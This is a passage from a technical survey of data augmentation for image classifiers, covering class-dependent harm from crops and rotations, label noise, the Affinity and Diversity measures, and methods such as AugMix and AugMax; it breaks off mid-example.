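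That network used Augerino, a method that learns how far to rotate its training images. Its training objective rewards a wider range of rotation, so the range grows until the rise in classification loss outweighs the reward. An adversarial search instead favors rotations that make labels conflict, because they raise the loss it maximizes. In another test, the label depended on both a cartoon character and whether the character was upright or upside down. The pictures were arranged so that rotations of up to 45° could never change the label, and Augerino learned roughly that range. *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization* (2021) describes a related method that learned a range of about 18° either way for ordinary MNIST.

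One range for all classes can still be wrong for some of them. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021) rotated MNIST digits through the full circle, except for 6s and 9s, which they rotated by at most 45°. Augerino learned a shared range of about 119°. The resulting network was less confident on upright 6s and often still classified a 6 as a 6 after it was rotated past 90°. A version with a separate range for each digit scored 97.49%, against 96.90% for the shared range. But when the researchers limited all rotations to 60°, the shared range did slightly better, with 98.55% against 98.18%. Separate ranges seem worthwhile only when classes differ a lot in how much transformation they can tolerate.

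### Gains on average, losses for some classes

Photographs have no rule as simple as the one that a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so researchers look for lost classes by measuring accuracy on each class separately. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with increasingly severe random crops, 20 networks at each setting. As the smallest permitted crop shrank from the whole image to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

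Their explanation starts from a simple theorem. If some transformed images no longer belong to their labelled class, a network that still fits every training label must disagree with the true labels somewhere. They then tested how much cropping each class survives by showing crops to six pretrained networks. Average accuracy across classes began to fall when less than about 30% of the image remained. For some classes 8% was enough, while accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. A single crop setting can therefore keep most examples recognizable in some classes but make many unrecognizable in others.

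Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found similar differences on smaller datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when crops removed 36% of the image's height and width. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10%, and was close to zero at 43%. Lost labels are probably not the only reason for the fall. At each setting, every training image was an enlarged fragment of the same size, while the test images showed whole garments, so the network was never trained on images like those in the test. A vision transformer was less affected or followed a different pattern.

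Balestriero and colleagues also found evidence that lost labels do not explain every drop in class accuracy. Varying weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and does not alter the images, produced similar gains in some classes and losses in others. The harm from crops also depended on the network. A statistical test ruled out any improvement from cropping for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, but for only 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Chance alone could produce the last two figures at the test's 95% confidence level.

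Much of the accuracy loss that cropping appears to cause comes from the test labels. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment and scored it with both ImageNet's original labels and ReaL, a revised set that accepts every plausible answer. For the 50 classes that cropping hurt most, the average drop was 5% with the original labels and 1% with ReaL. Accuracy on "barn spider", the most dramatic example in the 2022 paper, fell from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but with ReaL it was highest under the strongest cropping. The original drop therefore came largely from the network predicting a different acceptable label.

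Some of the accuracy loss was real. Measured with the ReaL labels, 37 classes lost more than 4%, though none lost more than 11%. Kirichenko and colleagues grouped the confusions behind the worst drops by type, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable.

| Relation between the confused classes | Share of confusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | frying pan and wok |
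| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same class | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Cropping a training image can remove the gown and keep the cap while the label remains "academic gown". From such crops, a network can learn to call a mortarboard on its own an academic gown. This is a real error, whereas confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake.

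Cropping can reduce accuracy on a class even when that class's own images still match their label. For example, strong crops of cars often show little except a wheel but keep the label "car". The network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, so accuracy on the wheel class falls. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the harmed classes by no longer cropping their images, but this left the cropped cars in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the classes whose false predictions had increased most, such as "car". For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that minimized the sum of two errors: other images wrongly given that label and images of the class that the network missed.

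| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops down to 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Crops down to 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No cropping of harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract false answers | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The new policy restores a little under half of the accuracy that the harmed classes lost to strong cropping, and it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.11 points. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped made their accuracy far worse. Finding the right classes and crop strengths takes a lot of computation, because it requires first training networks at several crop settings. The choice also relies on errors on validation images, so the gain might be smaller on new photographs.

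Training against imperceptible attacks also widens the differences in error between classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs whose pixels had small adversarial changes. On unaltered test images, average error rose from 20.87% to 32.17%, and the standard deviation of the error across classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78. Ambiguous labels do not explain the increase in spread this time, because it was slightly larger when the researchers scored the networks with ReaL labels.

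Extending each training label with a small entry recording the transformation applied to the image reduced the problem. The spread fell to 16.76 and the average error to 26.69%, both still worse than before adversarial training. The error under attack fell much further, from 70.32% to 32.70%. This last result needs more testing, because it comes from one network and one attack, a longer version of the one used in training. Such an attack can fail because the network's gradients are hard to follow, even if the network is not robust to other attacks.

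### What wrong labels do to training

How much harm a mislabelled image does depends on what it looks like. A blank frame labelled "cat" wastes some training but need not affect how the network classifies real photographs of cats, which is probably why TrivialAugment works despite a few such frames. A wheel labelled "car" looks like a real test image, so the network carries the error over to test images of wheels.

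An image's label can become partly wrong even if the image does not change class completely. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats the true label of an altered image as a set of probabilities. For example, an altered image might have a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being something else. If every image in a training set is like this and keeps the label "cat", the set has the equivalent of 10% wrong labels, even though "cat" is still the best single answer for each image. The paper proves that, under certain smoothness conditions and for small enough changes, the minimum amount of label noise grows with the size of the adversarial change.

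They also compared adversarial changes with random ones. They used an adversarially trained network to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained another network normally on the fixed results. When the changes were large enough, the second network's test error fell at first and rose later in training. Random noise caused no such rise, even when it was five times as large as the adversarial changes. Adversarial changes move an image towards another class, while random noise hides detail without pushing the image in any particular direction. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a consistent result, with no late rise in error when the permitted changes are small. Different networks also had their highest losses on much the same images, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the images and their labels. Both papers study changes to individual pixels, so they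 support the argument about rotations and crops only by analogy.

*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* offers a more general theory, for datasets in which a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong before augmentation begins. The altered copies do not count as additional data. The analysis also assumes that the loss has an upper limit $M$, that it changes by at most $\sigma$ for each unit of change in its input, and, for its first results, that training is a convex problem, one in which every local minimum is a global one. Training a deep network is not such a problem. If $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept, training tolerates wrong labels up to:

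$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon - \sigma\Delta_x}{\sigma\Delta_y}$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is the average distance between an image and its altered copy, and $\Delta_y$ is the average distance between the given and the correct labels. With $\sigma = \Delta_y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the limit is 30% wrong labels without augmentation. If augmentation moves images by 0.1 on average, the limit drops to 20%. But $\Delta_x$ is a poor measure of semantic drift. Mirroring a picture of a cat changes many pixels but not the class, yet it lowers the limit as much as an equally large change that makes the cat unrecognizable.

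A second result gives a condition for harm, meaning that wrong labels distort the best model at least as much with augmentation as without it. In simplified form, harm follows if either of two quantities is large enough:

$$\max\left\{\alpha\Delta'_y,\; \frac{\Delta_x}{r}\right\} \ge \frac{\sigma\eta_{\max} + \epsilon}{M}$$

The first quantity is the label error after augmentation, $\Delta'_y$, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The second compares how far an image moves on average with $r$, the distance beyond which the model's prediction becomes wrong. On the right, $\eta_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the distortion without augmentation and $\epsilon$ is a small remaining loss. This formula is more sensible than the first because it measures movement relative to $r$. However, $r$ only describes when the model fails, and a model can fail on an image that any person would recognize.

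No model can meet the theory's conditions for augmentation to help or harm. Let $d$ be the average difference between a model's outputs and those of the best model for the noisy data, and let $d'$ be the same difference after augmentation. Under the theory, augmentation helps if $d - d'$ is at least $K$ and harms if $d' - d$ is at least $K$. The outputs lie between 0 and some number $v$, so neither $d - d'$ nor $d' - d$ can exceed $v$. But $K$ is the sum of two average outputs plus $2v$, so it is at least $2v$.

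The paper's broadest claim is that augmentation is an "uncertainty amplifier", which makes learning less stable even when every label is correct. It supports this by showing that the upper bounds on error become looser when augmentation is included in the analysis. But the actual error can fall even when its upper bound loosens, and the paper has no experiments of its own. In the 2022 experiments it tries to explain, augmentation could substantially improve accuracy even with 80% wrong labels, as long as the mistakes did not depend on what the image showed. When they did, augmentation helped little and sometimes hurt. Labels that become wrong because a crop has removed the object are closer to mistakes that depend on the image.

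### Learning to ignore changes that matter

Training on altered images teaches a classifier to predict the same class before and after a change, which is called invariance. Augmentation aims for this when the change is irrelevant to the class, but training on changes that alter the class makes the classifier excessively invariant. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this problem by reversing the usual adversarial attack, so that the true label changes while the classifier's prediction stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an excessively invariant classifier still labels it a 3.

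To make such images automatically, they took an MNIST digit and found the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then changed the digit, within a fixed limit, to look more like that image. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Then they asked 40 people to classify 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

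| Permitted change | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white | 21% successful | 26% successful |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% successful | 88% successful |
| Any amount, but to few pixels (typically about 25) | 55% successful | – |

The limit of 0.3 was common in research on defending MNIST classifiers, and defences assumed that no change within it could alter the digit. People disagreed with that assumption for about a fifth of the automatically generated examples. On digits that people had relabelled at this limit, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues to resist changes of up to 0.3 never gave it. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often, and the drop in agreement was already visible in networks trained to resist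 changes smaller than 0.1.

The most striking case was a classifier proven to keep the original label on 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatically generated examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the change had turned the image into a different digit.

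Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this fault, because MNIST contains few digits between a 3 and a 5. A classifier can rely on features that happen to separate the tidy digits in the dataset and ignore the strokes that people use. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to human judgement, presumably because those changes made such features less reliable. Classifiers trained to resist large pixel changes still matched human judgement less well than an undefended one. These experiments cover only MNIST, the only dataset on which classifiers could resist large changes at the time.

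On photographs, pixel distance has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then separately added imperceptible random noise to the original that changed it by the same pixel distance. Any limit on pixel distance that permits the noise therefore also permits the pineapple. The paper also proves that no easy substitute exists. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the classification problem, since one could label any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

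## Measuring diversity and consistency

Pixel distance doesn't reliably show whether an image has kept its class, so researchers instead measure how a transformation affects a classifier. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk et al., 2020) introduced two such measures. Affinity estimates how closely transformed images match what a network already recognizes, and Diversity estimates how much new variation the transformation adds. The paper found that a useful augmentation needs some of both.

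### Affinity and Diversity

Affinity requires a network $m$ trained without augmentation. Let $D_{val}$ be a set of validation images, $D'_{val}$ the same images after transformation $a$, and $\mathcal{A}(m, D)$ the network's accuracy on a set $D$. Then:

$$\text{Affinity}(a) = \mathcal{A}(m, D'_{val}) - \mathcal{A}(m, D_{val})$$

Diversity requires another network, trained with the augmentation from the start. It is that network's average loss on the augmented training images at the end of training, on the reasoning that more varied images are harder to fit:

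$$\text{Diversity}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{D'_{train}}[L_{train}]$$

In the study, a network trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images classified 89.9% of the validation images correctly. Suppose a policy rotates half of those images by 45° and accuracy falls to 74.9%, giving the policy an Affinity of −15 percentage points. The unrotated half is as easy as before, so accuracy on the rotated half must have dropped by 30 points, to about 60%. People have little trouble recognizing pictures at that angle, so low Affinity can simply mean that the network has never seen tilted images. Diversity is the average training loss of a network trained with the policy, measured at the end of training. If that loss is 0.2, the policy's Diversity is 0.2.

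Affinity avoids the main fault of pixel distance, which counts mirroring a cat photo as a large change. In a demonstration with two clusters of points, shifting the points parallel to the class boundary left Affinity unchanged but increased a standard statistical distance between the original and shifted datasets.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, mostly single operations at various strengths and probabilities. Neither Affinity nor Diversity predicted test accuracy by itself. Some augmentations with an Affinity below −15 points, including rotating half the images by 45° and covering a quarter of each image with a square, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 2 points. Accuracy consistently rose with Affinity among augmentations with similar Diversity, and usually rose with Diversity among those with similar Affinity.

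They also varied the probability of a 60° rotation from 10% to 90%. Affinity fell linearly because the drop is proportional to the share of images rotated. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability. The two measures are more useful for explaining results than for choosing a policy, because measuring Diversity takes a full training run, after which one could measure test accuracy directly.

Another experiment tested whether altered images help because they differ from the originals or because there are more of them. The researchers altered each training image once and reused that copy throughout training. Almost every augmentation then did worse than no augmentation, and the few exceptions, all crops, were within the margin of error. The same random augmentations did better when the network received new copies on each pass. An altered image is evidently less useful for training than its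 original, and augmentation helps only because it supplies so many images.

### Switching augmentation off

Some harmful augmentations become useful if they stop partway through training. Turning every image upside down throughout training cut test accuracy by almost 50%. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues flipped the images only for the first third of training and then used the unaltered images, the network ended with slightly higher test accuracy than one trained without augmentation.

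One explanation is that the network readjusts to upright images, and for many harmful augmentations the switch only restored the accuracy reached without them. But a network trained first on mirrored images only, and then on the originals, outperformed one trained on a random mixture throughout. The originals were new to the first network at the switch, so switching added variety as well as realism. The reported gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several switching times for each augmentation and kept the best, which on ImageNet they chose by test accuracy.

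The finding suggests that a network can recover from overly severe transformations if milder ones follow. Adversarial AutoAugment instead strengthens its transformations as training goes on, so it might benefit from a final stretch on unaltered images.

### Three meanings of diversity

Training loss is only one way to define diversity. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *DivAug*, use the variance of a network's predictions across several altered copies of the same image. If $S$ is the set of copies, $\hat{p}(x')$ the list of class probabilities for copy $x'$, and $\bar{p}$ their average, then:

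$$\text{Variance Diversity}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x' \in S} \lVert \hat{p}(x') - \bar{p} \rVert^2$$

This formula does not need the label. It comes from an approximation of the training loss. For cross-entropy, the average loss over the copies is roughly the loss at the average prediction plus a penalty for variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_y] \approx -\log \bar{p}_y + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_y)}{2\,\bar{p}_y^{\,2}}$$

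Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy of an image and 0.5 on another. The average loss is 0.399. The average probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357, and the variance of 0.04 adds about 0.041, for a total of 0.397. So training on varied copies pushes the network to make the same prediction for all of them. This is good if they all still show a cat.

DivAug makes eight random copies of each image and trains on four. It picks the first at random, then favours copies whose predictions are far from those of the copies already picked. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10, it reached 98.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.7% and 83.3% for four copies picked at random. Selecting copies with varied predictions therefore helps when the number of training copies is fixed. But TrivialAugment reached almost the same accuracy by training on eight random copies.

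Liu and colleagues estimate that DivAug takes 4.5 times as much compute as RandAugment, while Adversarial AutoAugment takes at least 8 times as much. They also assume that making a prediction for an image takes half as much compute as training on it. On that assumption, predictions for eight copies take as much compute as training on four. This brings DivAug's total to about 8 times that of RandAugment, which removes most of its saving over Adversarial AutoAugment.

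A third definition concerns the choice of transformations and ignores the images. In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) measure the entropy of that choice, where $P(T_i)$ is the probability of picking transformation $T_i$ out of $n$:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(T_i)\log P(T_i)$$

Entropy is highest, at $\log n$, when all $n$ transformations are equally likely. Any search that selects some transformations more often than others has lower entropy, so Cho and Chunara conclude that random augmentation is more diverse than targeted augmentation. Their conclusion is compatible with Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' earlier description of Adversarial AutoAugment as a method that increases Diversity.

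Suppose we apply four different transformations separately to a cat image, and a cat-or-dog classifier's losses on the resulting images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. A random policy picks each transformation with 25% probability. A search for high loss might shift these probabilities to 5%, 5%, 20% and 70%. This example uses the current loss as a proxy for the loss at the end of training.

| Policy | Average loss | Variance of predictions | Entropy |
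|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.109 | 1.39 |
| Search for high loss | 1.31 | 0.063 | 0.87 |
| Always the hardest | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

The search raises diversity if measured by loss but lowers it if measured by entropy. Variance also falls in this example because most copies now get similar predictions, but higher loss need not mean lower variance. Of the five policies that Liu and colleagues compared, DivAug had both the highest variance and the highest loss. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that loss and entropy correlated well across their augmentations, but none of those augmentations came from a search that picks transformations by their loss.

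### Evil twins and forgetting

Random augmentation sometimes does worse than a targeted search, even though it has the highest entropy. Cho and Chunara attribute this to pairs of altered copies, the "evil twins" of their title, whose gradients push many of the network's weights in opposite directions. Learning from one copy then undoes part of what the network learned from the other, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

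They trained a network on MNIST digits rotated 45° clockwise, retrained it on the same digits at another angle, and then tested it again at the original angle. The conflict column gives the share of weights for which the two gradients had opposite signs.

| Difference between the two angles | Conflict | Accuracy at the original angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 26.1% | 98.7% |
| 30° | 30.6% | 92.1% |
| 50° | 33.0% | 62.4% |
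| 70° | 34.0% | 38.9% |
| 90° | 34.1% | 25.2% |

The forgetting is severe, but the experiment exaggerates it because training never returned to the original angle after the switch, whereas random augmentation keeps mixing all angles. The link between entropy and conflict is also weaker than the paper suggests. Its proof assumes that random changes to an image are larger than targeted ones, which does not follow from their higher entropy. A random choice among ten rotations between 1° and 2° has higher entropy than rotating every image by 60°, but it changes the images far less.

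As a remedy, Cho and Chunara periodically take the 80% of the network's weights that have changed most and average them with their values from a copy saved earlier in training. They tested this on networks that learn from one kind of image and must classify others. On the PACS benchmark, a network trained on photographs with RandAugment correctly classified 49.5% of paintings, cartoons and sketches, and averaging raised this to 58.4%. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on four other sets of digits, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.9%. The best earlier method in the comparison scored slightly lower on both tests, at 57.2% and 78.8%.

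These gains are large for a change that takes little extra compute, but they do not establish that forgetting was the cause. Weight averaging also helps networks in other settings, and averaging all the weights did nearly as well, with 57.0% on PACS and 77.8% on digits. Even without this change, plain random augmentation beat M-ADA, a method that trains on adversarial images, by 12 points on digits, though it trailed by 1.6 points on PACS.

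### How many real images an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, express the benefit of an augmentation as a number of additional real images. They trained networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of images $x$, once with augmentation ($f_{aug}$) and once without ($f_{ref}$). Each curve has the form $ax^{-c} + b$. The augmentation is worth:

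$$v(x) = f_{ref}^{-1}\big(f_{aug}(x)\big) - x$$

The inverse function $f_{ref}^{-1}$ gives the number of images that a network without augmentation would need to reach a given accuracy. A network trained with TrivialAugment on 50,000 real images reached an accuracy that would have required about 150,000 without augmentation.

That benefit shrank quickly as the number of real images grew. Mirroring helped less at first but stayed useful up to about 350,000 images, an estimate extrapolated beyond the available data. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity and consistency. TrivialAugment adds more variety, which matters most when real images are scarce, but its copies look less like real photographs and become a hindrance once there are enough real images.

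To separate diversity from consistency, researchers replaced each training image with a fixed number of altered copies. With one TrivialAugment copy per image, the network performed worse than it did with the originals, so the copies are less consistent with the test images than the originals are. The network performed better than it did with the originals when each image was replaced with two or four copies.

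The balance changes when the test images differ from the training images. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, replacing each original training image with a single TrivialAugment copy helped more than adding almost any number of ordinary images. Consistency with the training set is therefore the wrong goal if the network will face unfamiliar conditions. Geiping and colleagues also cite Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), who disagree with the Affinity study and find that how much an augmentation distorts the data does not determine its value.

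Augmentation can help even when the altered images look unlike any test image. In an artificial task where each class was one CIFAR-10 picture at every possible angle, random crops greatly improved accuracy, although no test image was a crop. Part of the benefit may arise because augmentation keeps the gradients noisy until late in training. This noise tends to lead to a flat minimum, a set of weights where small changes barely raise the loss. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) connects flatness to the images themselves and recommends densely covering the region close to each original.

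### Varying hardness and diversity separately

Most augmentation policies that are more diverse also make images harder, so comparing them cannot show which property matters. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) varied diversity and hardness independently. They trained networks against small pixel attacks and measured both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, called robustness. In this kind of training, robustness on test images often peaks and then declines while robustness on training images keeps rising.

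They defined hardness as a network's robustness on unaltered test images divided by its robustness on transformed ones. If, under attack, a network correctly classifies 50% of the original images but 40% of the rotated ones, the rotation's hardness is 1.25. They adjusted 12 operations to matching levels of hardness and fixed the position of crops and squares to hold diversity constant.

As hardness rose, the late decline in robustness became milder. A few operations at low hardness improved both robustness and accuracy. At moderate levels, robustness continued to rise while accuracy fell, and beyond that both fell. Li and Spratling attribute the falls to networks too small to fit such difficult images. Lost labels could also contribute at the highest strengths, but the researchers did not check for them. Network size clearly matters, though. AutoAugment raised the best robustness of a ResNet-18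 from 48.2% to 49.2% but lowered that of a much narrower network from 45.1% to 42.6%. Lost labels alone would not explain this difference.

They then held average hardness roughly constant and increased diversity in three ways. Drawing from up to ten operations instead of one improved both accuracy and robustness, most clearly when the operations were hard. Letting crops and squares fall anywhere in the image also improved both. Varying the strength around a fixed average improved accuracy for almost every operation, but robustness for only three. Increasing diversity was therefore safer than increasing hardness, which had an optimal level that depended on the network.

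IDBH, a policy designed on these principles, raised the ResNet-18's best robustness to 50.7% and its accuracy from 82.5% to 84.0%. Its successor, *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024), learns a policy for each image, using a reward that balances vulnerability to attack against a loss-based version of Affinity. A separate term keeps the probabilities of the operations close to equal, which keeps their entropy high. On a larger network, AROID reached a robustness of 55.9%, compared with 55.3% for IDBH and 52.3% for simple crops and flips. For the ResNet-18, its search took 9.5 hours of processor time, compared with 413 for IDBH.

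### The dispute over robustness

Other researchers doubt that individual augmentations make networks robust. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested methods such as Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Used alone, both made networks easier to attack than no augmentation did. They helped only when combined with flips, rotations and colour changes, which worked at least as well without them. The share of images altered also affected the results, but earlier studies had usually tested only one share.

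Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, attribute much of Mixup's apparent benefit to its softened labels, which divide the probability between classes. Under a one-step attack, a network trained with Mixup classified 21.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 3.9% for Mixup with ordinary labels and 4.6% without augmentation. Softened labels also raised accuracy with RandAugment from 6.4% to 43.5%.

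The one-step attack makes these gains look larger than they are. Against a stronger, multi-step attack, Mixup's accuracy was 6.2% even with softened labels. Li and Spratling had found a similar problem with earlier claims for AutoAugment. Its advantage over simple crops and flips shrank to half a point under a more reliable set of attacks.

The studies also tested different uses of augmentation. Li and Spratling added it to training on attacked images, while the other two groups mostly tested it as a substitute for such training. All three groups found it useful to combine varied operations. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports a similar result for training on attacked images that record many wavelengths of light. No single operation helped consistently, apart from a marginal gain from rotation, but robustness rose steadily as the pool of operations grew.

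### Ruined images and useful hard ones

Measuring diversity by the loss at the end of training can give ruined images a higher score than useful hard ones. Suppose one policy tilts 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and another replaces 10% of them with identical blank frames. If training lowers the loss on the tilted images to 0.1, they add 0.01 to the average training loss. The loss on the blank frames stays at about 2.3, so they add 0.23. By this measure, the blank frames contribute 23 times as much diversity as the tilted images.

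Variance has a similar weakness, because one blank copy among normal ones gets a very different prediction and raises the measured diversity. Entropy depends only on how evenly a policy chooses among transformations, so it is the same whether they are harmless or destructive.

The blank frames would have low affinity, but so would images like the sticker-covered photographs in LAION-C, many of which a network could classify after further training.

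Comparing the loss on transformed images before and after training with the augmentation would help to distinguish images that are merely hard from those that have lost their class. If a network trained only on unaltered images has a high loss on the transformed ones and training with the augmentation lowers it, the images probably still contained evidence of their class. The loss should be measured on transformed images that the network has not trained on, because networks can also memorize wrong labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found signs of such memorization in training against pixel attacks. The network began to fit the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images only late in training, just as its robustness on test images started to fall. Leaving those images out improved robustness. The excluded images were originals rather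 than altered copies, so the result shows that extreme difficulty can be harmful even without augmentation.

Even a low loss on new transformed images does not prove that their labels are still correct. A network that has learned to classify mortarboards as academic gowns will have a low loss on crops labeled "academic gown" that show only the cap.

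## Limiting the search to changes expected to be safe

The simplest way to avoid ruining images is to restrict the search to changes believed to keep the class, then look for the worst case among them. The resulting images need no check, because the method assumes that every change in the search space is safe. The space may consist of blends of ordinary edits, or of the changes a neural network makes to an image when its weights are slightly altered. Whether the labels stay correct depends on how accurate the designer's belief was, and on whether a space that is safe for random sampling is also safe when searched for the worst case.

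### Corruption benchmarks

Most of these methods are meant to improve accuracy on damaged photographs. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are copies of the ordinary test sets with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage added, each at five severities. Researchers keep these corruptions out of training, so the test measures accuracy on kinds of damage the network was not trained on. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks of that time misclassified 22% of ordinary ImageNet test images but 64% of those in ImageNet-C.

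On the CIFAR versions, the usual score is the average error over all corruptions and severities. On ImageNet-C, researchers divide a network's error by that of AlexNet. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, with $E_{c,s}$ as the error rate:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

If a network misclassifies 30% of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 60%, the network's score for fog is 50%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these scores over the 15 corruptions. An mCE of 70% therefore means that the network's error rate is, on average, 70% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 70% of images. The benchmarks give each corrupted image the label of its original, so they also assume that the corruptions don't change an image's class.

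### AugMix blends random chains of operations

A long sequence of operations produces varied images but soon makes them unrecognizable. AugMix gets its variety from blending instead. It applies three separate chains to the original image, each with one to three random operations at random strengths. It then averages the three results pixel by pixel and blends that average with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

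Here $c_i(x)$ is the output of chain $i$. The weights $w_i$ are positive and sum to 1, and $m$ is the original's share of the blend. With the default settings, AugMix draws both the weights and $m$ uniformly at random, so the original supplies half of the blend on average. Even if one chain pushes the cat out of the frame, the cat usually remains faintly visible in the blend. But the original's share is below 0.1 for one image in ten.

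The operations come from AutoAugment's list, including rotations and shifts but not brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness or Cutout. Hendrycks and colleagues left those five out because they resemble the test corruptions, not because they could make labels wrong.

The training loss treats the blends cautiously. It applies cross-entropy only to the original image and adds a term that compares the network's predictions for the original and two blends:

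$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{mix1}};\, p_{\text{mix2}})$$

The second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions lie from their average. It is zero when they agree and cannot exceed $\log 3$, about 1.10. A blend that no longer shows a cat therefore adds a limited penalty, whereas cross-entropy with the label "cat" could grow without limit. The term still pushes the network to make the same prediction for that blend as for the original.

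Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of AugMix contributes, using a Wide-ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10-C. Standard crops and flips gave an error of 26.9%, and one random chain per image lowered it to 17.0%. Blending several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the divergence term lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the gain thus comes from random variety, while blending contributes about four points. Some of blending's gain may come from better-preserved labels, but blending also creates new variety, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and the error on ordinary images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

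### AugMax searches for the hardest blend

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, keep the chains random and search only over the blending weights. A blend changes smoothly with its weights, so ordinary gradients can guide the search and it needs no controller network. To keep the $w_i$ positive with a sum of 1, AugMax computes them from unrestricted numbers $p_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}}$$

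The search starts from random values between 0 and 1. Each step moves $m$ and every $p_i$ by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss, and keeps $m$ between 0 and 1. It stops as soon as the network misclassifies the blend, or after ten steps (five on ImageNet).

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier receives a cat photo and two altered versions of it, each produced by a different chain. Chain A reduces the number of colours, and chain B tilts and slants the picture. The classifier's log-odds for "cat", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "cat" to that of "dog", are 3 for the original, 2 after chain A and −1 after chain B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the log-odds blend in the same proportions as the pixels, which is not true of a real network. The search starts with $m = 0.5$ and $p_A = p_B = 0.5$.

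| Step | Share of original ($m$) | Weight of chain B | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
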